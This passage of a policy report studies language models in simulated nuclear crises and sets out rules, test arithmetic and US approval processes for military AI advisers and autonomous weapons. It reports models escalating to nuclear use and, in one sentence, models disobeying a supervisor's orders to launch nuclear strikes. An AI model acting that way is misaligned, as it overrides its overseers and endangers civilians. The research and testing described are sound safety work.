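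If one model does all four jobs, its mistakes can reinforce each other. If the summary omits the steering failure, the ranking and the forecast will both treat the collision as deliberate, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Automation bias makes this worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the US Military Academy with the general public, suggests that training can reduce that bias.

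Promises of human control over nuclear weapons do not cover most uses of AI models to advise on crisis decisions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having made such a promise in some form, a broader count than Horowitz's four.

### Early experiments

The first simulations tested models that are now several generations old. In *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) warned policymakers on the basis of a game in which a single model played eight countries for 14 simulated days. Elbaum and Panter (2025) describe the game's design in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, and later reran a version of it. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, and ran each simulation ten times.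 Countries chose from 27 actions, with scores ranging from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

That game had no human players for comparison. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave one crisis near Taiwan to 214 national security experts in 48 teams, and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate similar teams in 80 games for each set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let a new AI weapon pick targets. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. Their discussions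 kept up a "farcical harmony", so they would not have given a commander the dissent that a real staff meeting can.

Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, asked five language models to respond to a military crisis in their own words, 20 times per simulation. No two answers matched in meaning. For most of the models, rewording the question without changing its meaning could alter the advice more than the models' built-in randomness did.

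### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games, totalling 329 turns, between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led a fictional nuclear power loosely modelled on the United States or the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, it assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the actions from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only descriptions in words.

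At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear step, and a rule simulating accidents raised that choice to the maximum. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, and no model chose any of them in about 650 decisions. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks.

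GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most between scenarios. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, and its typical peak score was 175, just above the level of nuclear signalling. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight and its typical peak was 900, beyond a threat of strategic nuclear attack. Someone who tested it only without deadlines would have called it cautious. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so they may not explain the whole change.

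The models also misjudged each other. On the last turn of one game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would use only conventional forces because GPT-5.2 had not carried out its earlier threats, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign. A forecast based on past behaviour can fail this way when the opponent's situation changes. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tested models' forecasts in a real war, using the early stages of the 2026 Middle East conflict and giving the models only the information available at the time. They were generally more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on ambiguous political ones with several actors. A's staff might therefore get a useful estimate of how long B's frigate can stay at sea, but a much poorer one of whether B's government will back down.

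Payne suggests that the lack of concessions may come from the models' training or fear for their reputation. The rules of the game are at least as plausible an explanation. The side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so a concession usually helped the opponent win. Some prompts also included a warning that the model's opportunity might not come again.

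Different models behaved differently under the same rules, so the rules cannot explain the difference. In the same alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini reached a threat of strategic nuclear attack within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Each pairing played only one game, so some of that difference could be chance.

### Different answers to the same question

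Jensen and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without giving them an incentive to win. They presented 76 escalation scenarios and asked the models to choose one of five responses, from no escalation to nuclear use. They varied the wording and the country the model was advising, and asked every question five times. Together with 75 scenarios on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, this produced about 380,000 answers.

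Jensen and colleagues found that every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its escalation answers, and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. Payne's games look far more escalatory, but they averaged about 31 decisions each, counting both sides. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of games would include it. For 95 per cent of games to include it, the chance per decision would have to be about 9 per cent. Repetition therefore explains part of the gap, and differences in rules and scenarios probably explain much of the rest.

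The answers also varied between runs. Only 43 per cent of the escalation questions got the same answer in all five runs, with rates ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. On 24 per cent of the questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

A single query can therefore fail to reveal that a model sometimes gives dangerous advice. Suppose a model recommends firing on B's frigate in 20 per cent of its answers to one question. An officer who asks once has an 80 per cent chance of not seeing that recommendation. The chance is still 33 per cent after five queries and falls below 5 per cent only after 14.

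The models also advised some countries differently from others, choosing nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this difference may be appropriate, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) tested an earlier generation of models and found that they gave less escalatory advice to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. The two benchmarks asked different questions, but the contrast is a good reason not to assume that a bias found in one model will appear in its successor.

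The language a model reasons in can affect its advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models whether a nuclear-armed country should destroy a defenceless opponent, with 30 runs for each combination of model, scenario and language. When the armed side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. With an added instruction to write out all its analysis in English, it launched in 93 per cent of English runs. When told to reason in Japanese about the same English prompt, it launched in 37 per cent. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

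Touchent built the game so that launching guaranteed victory without retaliation, and presented it as a board game because some models refused to answer the question directly. The launch rates are therefore a poor guide to the advice models would give in a real crisis. The differences between prompts are better evidence, because the strategic situation stayed the same and an instruction about how to write up the analysis should not change a model's decision on whether to launch a nuclear attack.

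### Whether training and prompts can help

Rivera and colleagues stress that the most escalatory model in the 2024 simulations was also the only one that had not been trained on human ratings of its answers. This suggests that such training makes models more restrained, though the evidence is a single model. Payne suspects that it also explains GPT-5.2's caution in the open-ended games. If so, the training raised the threshold for escalation, but the threshold could still shift. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which stronger reasoning did not prevent catastrophic choices. The study tested 12 models, including the early reasoning models o1 and o3-mini. In some simulated cases, models disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes.

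Prompts can have a large effect on how much a model escalates. Elbaum and Panter ran ten simulations for each change they made to Mistral-7B's prompts or settings. Mistral-7B is a small model with little safety training. Asking it to write private notes on ways to de-escalate before it acted lowered its average escalation score from 6.37 to 2.76. Reducing the randomness of its answers lowered the score to 3.33, while a 50-word summary of research on escalation made little difference.

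Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but testing one small model is weak support for that conclusion. Their score also did not measure whether countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave up everything could have scored very well. Restraint can be bad advice too. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 kept holding back and its opponents took advantage.

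Prompts can also make the advice more aggressive. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight models play out the dispute over Greenland in 3,604 games. All eight escalated more when the prompt framed the dispute around possible American coercion. Prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back near its original level, at least in English. Whoever writes the briefing can therefore shift the advice, perhaps without meaning to.

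### Simulated crises as evidence

A model may treat a simulated crisis as a game in which nobody dies. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) does not claim that its models' behaviour directly mirrors that of human decision-makers or states. An officer asking about a real collision would also supply different information from a researcher describing a fictional one, so the advice could be better or worse than in a game.

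The scoring can mislead as well. On the scale of the 2024 game, 30 offers of peace talks would cancel out one nuclear attack. Payne's scale ranks the actions sensibly, but a rise from 175 to 900 does not mean five times as much danger. Fixed menus also leave out options. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, the models chose it 19 per cent of the time. Across all the topics, the alternatives the models proposed were mostly combinations of the listed options or versions with conditions attached.

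*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1, with American university students in four exercises. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time. In the second round of the three exercises that had one, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round, so escalation alone does not prove that a model is faulty. However, the models' explanations mostly stressed stability and cooperation, so an officer should not judge how dangerous an option is by how calmly the model justifies it.

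None of these simulations measured whether a model's advice changed a human commander's decisions, which is what a navy most needs to know. A could test this by giving the same crises to teams of officers with and without the model. If 10 per cent of teams fired without it and 20 per cent fired with it, A would need about 200 teams in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, whereas Lamparth and colleagues had 48 teams in total.

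Such an experiment should use the exact system the staff will have because, as Jensen and colleagues point out, its instructions, documents and tools may change how the model behaves. Some scenarios should have a known right answer, such as checking the sensors in a scenario based on the false alarm of June 1980. The players should be able to ask for more information or make a conditional offer, and should not earn points for using force. A would have to repeat at least part of the experiment whenever the supplier updated the model.

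### Rules for using a model as an adviser

Until such results exist, a navy has to set its rules on partial evidence.

| Practice | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Limit which questions staff may ask | Some: forecasts of a real war were better on logistics than on politics |
| Require an option that holds or lowers tension | Indirect: prompts about de-escalation calmed one small model |
| Repeat the query with reworded facts and report the spread | Strong that answers vary, none that seeing the spread improves decisions |
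| Make a second analysis without the model | A proposal, which these simulations did not test |
| Allow no direct path from the model's output to orders | A proposal |
| Keep records for later review | A proposal |

#### Permitted questions

A's staff could ask the model which reports mention the collision, how soon a tug could arrive, or what the best arguments against a plan are. They can check the first two answers and judge the third for themselves. If they ask whether B intends to attack, or whether to fire, they should not treat the reply as a finding. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) proposes a similar division, in which software that gathers intelligence has more freedom and a human must approve choosing and attacking targets.

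Summaries need a separate check. If one report out of 200 mentions the steering failure, an officer who reads 20 at random has a 10 per cent chance of finding it. A better check is for a person to read every report from the units directly involved and search the rest for words such as "steering" without using the model.

#### An option that lowers tension

Payne's models had eight concessions available and never used them, so a model won't necessarily recommend a peaceful option just because it is on the list. The rule is meant to help the admiral, who may choose an option that the model ranked last. A model can also meet the requirement by suggesting something nobody would accept. Staff should therefore ask for the same detail on every option, including its disadvantages and how long it would remain available. After the collision, one option might be to move the boats back 5 kilometres and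 ask B for an explanation within an hour.

#### Rewording and repeating

Suppose A's staff ask the model the same question 20 times with each of two descriptions of a collision. The model recommends firing in 3 answers when they write that B's boat "struck" theirs, and in 14 when they write that it "attacked" theirs. The staff should report both figures to the admiral, because the difference shows that the advice depends on whether the collision was deliberate, which the model cannot determine. The staff can also reorder the options or swap the two countries' names to see whether the advice changes.

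An officer who wants a particular recommendation can keep asking a model until it gives that answer. If the model recommends firing in 20 per cent of its answers, an officer who asks up to five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting that recommendation. The staff should therefore fix the number of queries in advance and report every answer. Consistent answers can still be wrong. Gemini gave the most consistent answers to the escalation questions from Jensen and colleagues, and it also recommended nuclear use most often.

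#### A second analysis

At least one officer should work from the original reports and write down a conclusion before seeing the model's. This takes people and time that a small staff may not have. An officer with only ten minutes could answer just two questions: what is known to have happened, and what else could explain it? If there is no time for that, the commander should decide without the model, since nobody can check its conclusion.

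#### Separation from orders

The model should run on a system that cannot send commands to the boats or change their weapons status. The model can draft the routine parts of an order, but an officer should personally enter the target, the area and the expiry time on a separate system. Typing these by hand introduces errors, so a second person should check the coordinates. These steps add delay, but the decisions on which a staff would consult a language model usually take minutes or hours. Where only seconds are available, as in missile defence, a language model should have no part in the decision.

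#### Records

Annett and Giordano propose continuously archiving a system's outputs and its operators' inputs. For a language model, the archive should hold the exact wording of each query, the documents supplied, the model's version and every answer, including those the staff discarded. It should also hold the officer's separate conclusion, so that reviewers can see whether the model's advice changed anyone's mind. When a new version arrives, A can run the old queries on it and compare the advice. A should keep the archive off any network that B might reach, because it would show B which responses A had considered and which it had ruled out.

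## Testing and approving a system before use

A language model that gives bad advice in an exercise harms nobody, so A's staff can keep testing theirs between crises. But a weapon that chooses its own targets needs most of its testing before it first goes to sea with live missiles. Ordinary weapons trials cover only part of what can go wrong. They show whether a missile flies straight, a radar detects targets at the promised range and the equipment survives salt water.

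### What ordinary trials miss

Testers run too few trials to catch rare events. A boat that makes a serious mistake in one encounter out of 5,000 has a 96 per cent chance of completing 200 practice encounters without making one.

Range tests also rarely include an opponent who adapts, because the targets usually follow a plan. B would study A's boats and exploit patterns in how they behave. A can appoint a team to play B, reward it for making the boats misbehave and let it change its methods from day to day. Such a team will find many weaknesses, but its members may share some of the designers' assumptions about how B fights.

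The hardest failures to find are acts that follow the rules but are wrong for the crisis. Suppose a boat's rule is to fire on anything within 500 metres, and it sinks a drifting vessel. It would pass a trial, because it detected the vessel, fired in time and hit it. The mistake is in the requirement, so testing the boat against that requirement will not reveal it. A could instead show recordings of the trials to officers playing B's captain, limited to what B's sensors could have detected, and ask whether they would have opened fire. If 4 out of 20 officers would have fired in response to a manoeuvre that A's engineers consider routine, A should change the manoeuvre.

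### How many trials are enough

Suppose a boat makes a serious mistake with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers often ask for 95 per cent confidence, so they find the p at which this chance is only 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If the boat completes n trials without a serious mistake, testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is no higher than about 3/n.

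| Trials without a failure | Failure rate they support | Time at 20 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Below 1 in 10 | 2 days |
| 300 | Below 1 in 100 | 15 days |
| 3,000 | Below 1 in 1,000 | 5 months |
| 30,000 | Below 1 in 10,000 | 4 years |

A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the navy would need about 47,000 trials to support the same limit of 1 in 10,000. Good systems will often fail at least once. A boat with a true rate of 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, has a 78 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in 30,000 trials. The navy should therefore decide before testing how many failures it will accept for a given number of trials, because otherwise its engineers will be tempted to explain the first one away.

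Even one serious mistake per 10,000 encounters may be too many. If each of A's twelve boats meets 30 vessels a day, the force has 360 encounters a day and would make a serious mistake about once every four weeks.

The failure rate also depends on which encounters a boat has. Suppose one encounter in 100 is odd, perhaps because the other vessel has lost its engine or is turning hard to avoid a net. If the boat mishandles 1 per cent of the odd encounters and none of the others, its failure rate is 1 in 10,000. In a crisis, one encounter in ten might be odd, and the same boat would then fail in 1 encounter in 1,000. Evidence from quiet waters can therefore make a boat look much safer than it will be in a crisis, when mistakes matter most.

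Testers can use the same arithmetic to save time by running only odd encounters. Three hundred such trials without a failure support a failure rate below 1 per cent in those encounters. If only one encounter in 100 is odd, they provide as much evidence as 30,000 trials with the usual mixture. This works only if the boat handles ordinary encounters correctly and the testers have thought of the right odd ones. Also, twelve identical boats watching the same trawler provide evidence closer to that of one trial than of twelve.

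### Retesting after an update

A software update puts this evidence in doubt because the trials tested a version that the boats no longer run. If A's supplier issued an update every month, the navy would have to run 1,000 trials a day to complete 30,000 new ones for each update.

How much of the earlier test evidence still applies depends on the change. A new engine controller on a separate computer probably doesn't affect the evidence about target recognition. Retraining the recognition model could change its output for any image, so earlier recognition tests should no longer count. Engineers can be wrong about what a change affects, as Knight Capital was when new orders activated a function it had stopped using nine years earlier.

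An easier check is to run recordings of old encounters through both versions and compare their decisions. If the versions disagree in 40 of 100,000 encounters, people can examine all 40. The comparison catches many accidental changes, but only in situations the boats have already recorded.

The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons requires tests after every change to confirm that critical safety features still work, using automated tools wherever feasible. Testers must also look for new "operating states". If an update adds a mode in which a jammed boat sails back to the frigate, for example, that mode would need its own tests. A change in how the boat moves between modes might require new trials of the whole system.

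Before a weapon enters service, the directive also requires proof that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This requirement is sensible, but each quick correction weakens the evidence on which officials approved the weapon. AI makes updates even easier to produce. Pentagon rules that took effect on 8 September 2026 treat AI-generated code as unverified and require a person to approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

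### Simulation and staged fielding

A simulator can run 30,000 encounters overnight. It can also repeat situations that would be too dangerous to test at sea, such as a near collision with a crewed ship, and vary them until the software fails. But if the simulator misrepresents one in 1,000 of the situations the boats will meet, the boats could fail in all of those, and even a million simulated runs without a failure would not reveal the problem.

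Engineers can measure part of this error by repeating some simulated encounters with real boats. If 300 repeats all turn out as the simulator predicted, the simulator is probably wrong in fewer than 1 per cent of encounters of that kind. It is still least reliable at predicting B's behaviour, because A has to guess how B's software and captains would react.

Fielding a system in stages provides evidence from real waters while limiting the harm from a mistake. A's boats could begin with their weapons disconnected, recording each target they would have attacked. At 360 encounters a day, the twelve boats would reach 30,000 encounters in 83 days, compared with four years on the test range. Staff would then check every recorded decision to fire. In the next stage, an officer would have to approve each attack. After that, two boats could operate under supervision far from the shoal, and the others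 would follow only if those two met a standard set in advance.

The 83 days would provide only limited evidence. Many of the encounters would involve the same few dozen fishing boats, and B would probably not attack during that time, so the record would contain few real threats and even a boat that never fired would have a perfect record. B may also behave differently towards boats that it believes are unarmed. Testing two boats cannot show what happens when all twelve react to each other, so that danger would first appear in the last stage, when the most weapons are live.

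### Crisis tests

Testers should therefore follow ordinary trials with tests that recreate the worst moments of a crisis. The numbers below are examples for A's boats on a tense patrol.

| Test | What the testers do | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous intruder | Send craft that look threatening but are not, mixed with some real attacks | No shot at a crewed craft without an officer's approval, and at least 9 in 10 simulated missiles engaged |
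| Lost link | Cut or degrade the link at the worst moment | No new attack on a ship after the link fails, and the planned lost-link behaviour every time |
| Ceasefire in mid-mission | Send the order while some boats are firing and one is out of contact | Every boat in contact stops attacking within 10 seconds, and staff can name the one that has not confirmed |
| Opposing automated systems | Let a rival team's boats provoke A's boats and shoot back | No first shot by A's boats at a ship, and a pause by the third exchange that only a person lifts |
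| Mass failure | Give all twelve boats the same fault at once | Wrong engagements stay within the planned cap, and the crew stops the boats within a minute |

#### Ambiguous intruders

The intruders should include a fishing boat that drifts towards A's boat without power, a coast guard cutter that approaches fast and then stops, and a warship that switches on its fire-control radar by mistake. The test includes the real attacks because software that ignored everything would otherwise pass. Testers should use an ordinary crew, not the engineers who built the system, and should not tell the crew which kind of craft is coming.

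#### Lost links

Pulling out the antenna cable is the easiest way to test how an uncrewed boat handles a lost link, but it is the least informative, because links in a crisis often fail only in part. The boat might still send reports but receive no orders, so the officers watching its position on a screen believe they control it. Or each order might arrive 40 seconds late. Testers should also restore the link in the middle of an engagement and check that the boat does not resume an attack or carry out old orders left in a queue.

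#### A ceasefire

Testers should send the order to stop firing when one missile is already in the air and another boat is about to fire. Besides stopping the boats, the staff have to tell the government when it can safely promise that all firing has ended. If they say noon and a boat fires at five past, they have failed, even if the boat obeyed the order as soon as it received it. Testers should also send some forged orders, which the boats should reject. They should include a genuine order with an expired code to see how the staff deal with a boat that wrongly rejects it.

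#### Opposing systems

The rival team needs to write its own software without access to A's. The team should try several policies, such as answering every shot with two, copying whatever A's boats do, or approaching and retreating repeatedly. Most of these exchanges have to be simulated, though real boats can do the manoeuvring with their weapons disconnected. A pass shows that A's boats do not escalate against the policies the team tried, but B's boats may still behave in a way that nobody tested.

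#### Mass failure

Testing one boat at a time cannot reveal a fault that matters only when every boat has it. To find such faults, testers could move all twelve boats' estimated positions 3 kilometres towards B's coast, set every clock an hour slow so that permissions expire late, or insert the same false radar return into each boat. They should also check what A has left after the crew stops the boats, because a frigate's crew may feel pressure to shoot first if the ship loses its whole escort.

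#### What a pass is worth

A navy might manage 20 full runs of each crisis test. By the arithmetic above, 20 runs without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 14 per cent (3/n slightly overstates the limit at such small numbers). These tests are therefore much better at finding faults than at proving that none remain. A single failure should stop approval until engineers have found the cause, corrected it and repeated the whole set of tests, because the correction is itself an update. The people who set the pass criteria should not work for the company or office that built the boats.

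### The American approval process

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, also sets out its approval process. The current public version, from January 2023, bans no particular weapon. Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office that receives requests for review, told reporters this and called the new text "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

#### Which systems need senior review

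Autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials unless they fall under one of four exemptions. If A's navy followed the American rules, its systems would be treated roughly like this:

| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A boat that can attack only targets an officer has selected | No | It is semi-autonomous and has no autonomous mode |
| The frigate's missile defence, with the crew watching | No | It is supervised defence of a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks |
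| A boat that shoots down missiles aimed at itself, with an officer watching | No | It is supervised defence of an uncrewed vessel |
| A jammer that chooses which radars to jam | Probably not | It applies non-lethal, non-physical force to equipment |
| A boat that can choose which of B's ships to attack | Yes | No exemption covers it |
| A submersible that hunts warships while out of contact | Yes | No exemption covers it |

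The directive does not apply to mines, cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons, so it would not cover the software that advises A's admiral.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vessels matters most in a crisis. It covers weapons that attack "materiel", meaning equipment rather than people. But a crewed ship is also equipment, so the wording arguably lets a supervised uncrewed boat fire on a crewed ship in self-defence without senior review. The exemption for defending crewed ships is limited to sudden or massed attacks, while the one for uncrewed vessels has no such condition. The reverse would make more sense, since only the crewed ship has people aboard to protect.

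A boat that keeps choosing targets after B jams its link might not be exempt from senior review. The directive defines a supervised system as one whose operators can step in before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon fails, and it lists jamming among the causes of failure. Operators can't step in once this boat's link is jammed, so on a strict reading it was never a supervised system and needs the review.

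#### The two reviews

Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

At the first review, the officials check that the design allows commanders to exercise appropriate human judgement, keeps the system within the intended time and area, accounts for risks to things that are not targets, and makes failures less likely and less harmful. There must also be a preliminary legal review and a plan for realistic tests, including tests against an opponent's countermeasures.

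By the second review, the developers must have demonstrated that crews can use the weapon with proper judgement, that the tests assessed its reliability in realistic conditions, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly. They also need a final legal review, suitable training, and a system for detecting changes in the surroundings, the data or the way people use the weapon.

The directive says that the standard of testing should match the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, but it gives no failure rate or number of trials. It makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds. Under the directive, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission. That is reasonable, since a weapon that never fires cannot accomplish its mission. But the three officials must decide what is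 acceptable, and neither list of requirements mentions escalation. They could ask for the crisis tests described above, but the directive does not require them to.

#### Changes and waivers

An approved weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. A year of monthly updates could produce a very different weapon even if no single update changed it enough to require new reviews. A's navy could avoid this by comparing each new version with the one officials approved, not with last month's.

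The deputy defence secretary can waive the whole review "in cases of urgent military need". A commander is likely to ask for a waiver in a crisis, when a mistake could do the most damage. The directive does not limit how long a waiver lasts.

Outsiders can't tell how well the process works. The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons it has reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

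For a report of 14 October 2026, GAO surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, and four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI. Ten is a small sample, and some of the projects were at an early stage. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the office that helps teach the tenets had filled only three of its ten posts by February. The Pentagon's latest budget request would also cut funding for its independent operational test office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

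#### A British comparison

Britain's rules apply to a system because it uses AI, not because it is a weapon. The Ministry of Defence published them in November 2024 as JSP 936, and they cover AI throughout the armed forces, including software that only gives advice. The language model that advises A's admiral would come under JSP 936 but not the American directive. A simple gun that selected targets by fixed rules, without AI, could come under the directive but not JSP 936, though Britain would still review its safety and legality in other ways. Under JSP 936, each major part of the ministry has to name a senior officer responsible for its use of AI, and riskier projects need approval at a higher level.

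### The order to rewrite the directive

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, allowed 90 days for updating the directive, until 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the one to use. The Pentagon may have finished an update without releasing it, since NDTV reported that it approved its new targeting doctrine in April without public disclosure.

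The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives few instructions about what the new directive should contain. The directive must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's wider policy of combining faster adoption with assurance. Under that policy, agencies are to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and give staff the most advanced AI models without delay. They must also test AI rigorously and ensure that it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

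The memorandum defines reliability as performing as required under given conditions, while robustness includes conditions outside those the system was meant for. This distinction is useful for testing because ordinary trials mostly measure reliability and crisis tests mostly measure robustness. The memorandum also ordered standard test methods within 120 days and plans for an AI test range, if money is available. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the whole document as a shift from putting caution first to putting speed first. The memorandum does require testing, but whoever writes the new rules will decide how much proof is needed.

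#### Gallego's objections

A week after the president signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine combat veteran, warned Hegseth in a letter that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American or allied troops and on civilians in countries that host American forces (Gallego, 2026). Those countries might then stop American forces from using their bases or airspace. An adversary that wanted this outcome could manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident.

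This kind of trickery could also start a crisis. B would not have to defeat A's boats if it could lure one into firing on a third country's ship. A can guard against this by testing its boats against a team that tries to cause an incident, which takes longer than testing against a team that tries to win a battle.

Gallego also doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis, and asked whether the Pentagon had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory and assigned staff to prevent civilian harm. Gallego raised these concerns before the new policy was written, and the memorandum did not order the Pentagon to weaken its reviews. The deadline was for rewriting the policy, not for testing weapons. But a rushed policy can easily lead to shorter tests if it doesn't specify who must do them.

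#### The case for faster fielding

The strongest argument for speed is that troops may die while a useful defence waits for approval. Hegseth applied this argument to defences against small drones in a memo signed on 28 September. Commanders must weigh both the risk of delay and the risk of using the weapon, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Legal reviews should take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the information they need. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. If early tests indicate a low or manageable risk, officials are to grant interim approval while the paperwork continues. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that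 the Pentagon issued a corrected copy of the memo in November.

It can be right to install a defensive weapon before testing is finished, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose drones hit a base once a month and a new gun would stop half of those hits. Waiting six more months for tests would allow three hits the gun could have prevented. If those tests would reduce the chance of shooting down a friendly aircraft from 2 per cent a year to 1 per cent, they would prevent, on average, one such loss in a century of use. The commander should probably install the gun now, keep it switched off when friendly aircraft are due, and finish the tests later.

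The same calculation gives a different result for A's boats. Before any fighting, A loses little if an officer keeps approving each attack for another six months, and a mistaken shot at B's frigate could start a war. The rule against repeated reviews should also be applied with care. Another service's tests of whether a gun survives heat and dust are worth reusing, but the gun's record against drones over an empty desert is weak evidence of how it would respond to airliners near a city, even though the drones are the same.

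The Pentagon's new targeting doctrine extends the argument from defence to attack. According to NDTV, it says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". If that is right, it is a reason to begin testing such systems early, though showing that they are safe would still take as many trials.

### Congress and the fiscal 2027 defence act

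The directive is only a policy, so the Pentagon can change it at any time. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence act would write the directive's review process into law and add detail. According to the Arms Control Association, systems would have to let operators supervise and stop them, include fail-safes for manual control, and keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The operational test office would have to ensure that the systems work against adaptive opponents, which would be difficult with a third of its present budget. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so it aims to regulate them without discouraging their use.

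The most useful tool for testing may be a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are much more common than disasters. If there are 100 near misses for each wrongful attack, a fleet could discover a dangerous pattern from them in a few weeks instead of several years. The database would depend on crews reporting mistakes that might embarrass them.

Much of the committee's text follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill would have the Pentagon sort weapons by how much human judgement they need to reduce risks to its own personnel and to civilians (U.S. Senate, 2026). That test leaves out the risk of escalation, so a boat that could start a war by sinking an uncrewed vessel might fall into a lenient category.

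The House bill would require the Pentagon to update the directive but gives it more freedom over the content. One provision goes further than the directive by calling for guidelines on AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports. These guidelines would cover the kind of software that advises A's admiral.

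None of these provisions was law at the start of December. Richman (2026) reports in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* that negotiators were still working on a compromise on 3 December, and that John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said a text might appear that weekend as part of a larger spending bill. The main dispute Richman describes is over money for the war with Iran. Both bills expire if Congress does not pass the act by 3 January 2027, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, so the rules on autonomous weapons could well return in next year's bill.

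### Project Agincourt and the Autonomous Warfare Command

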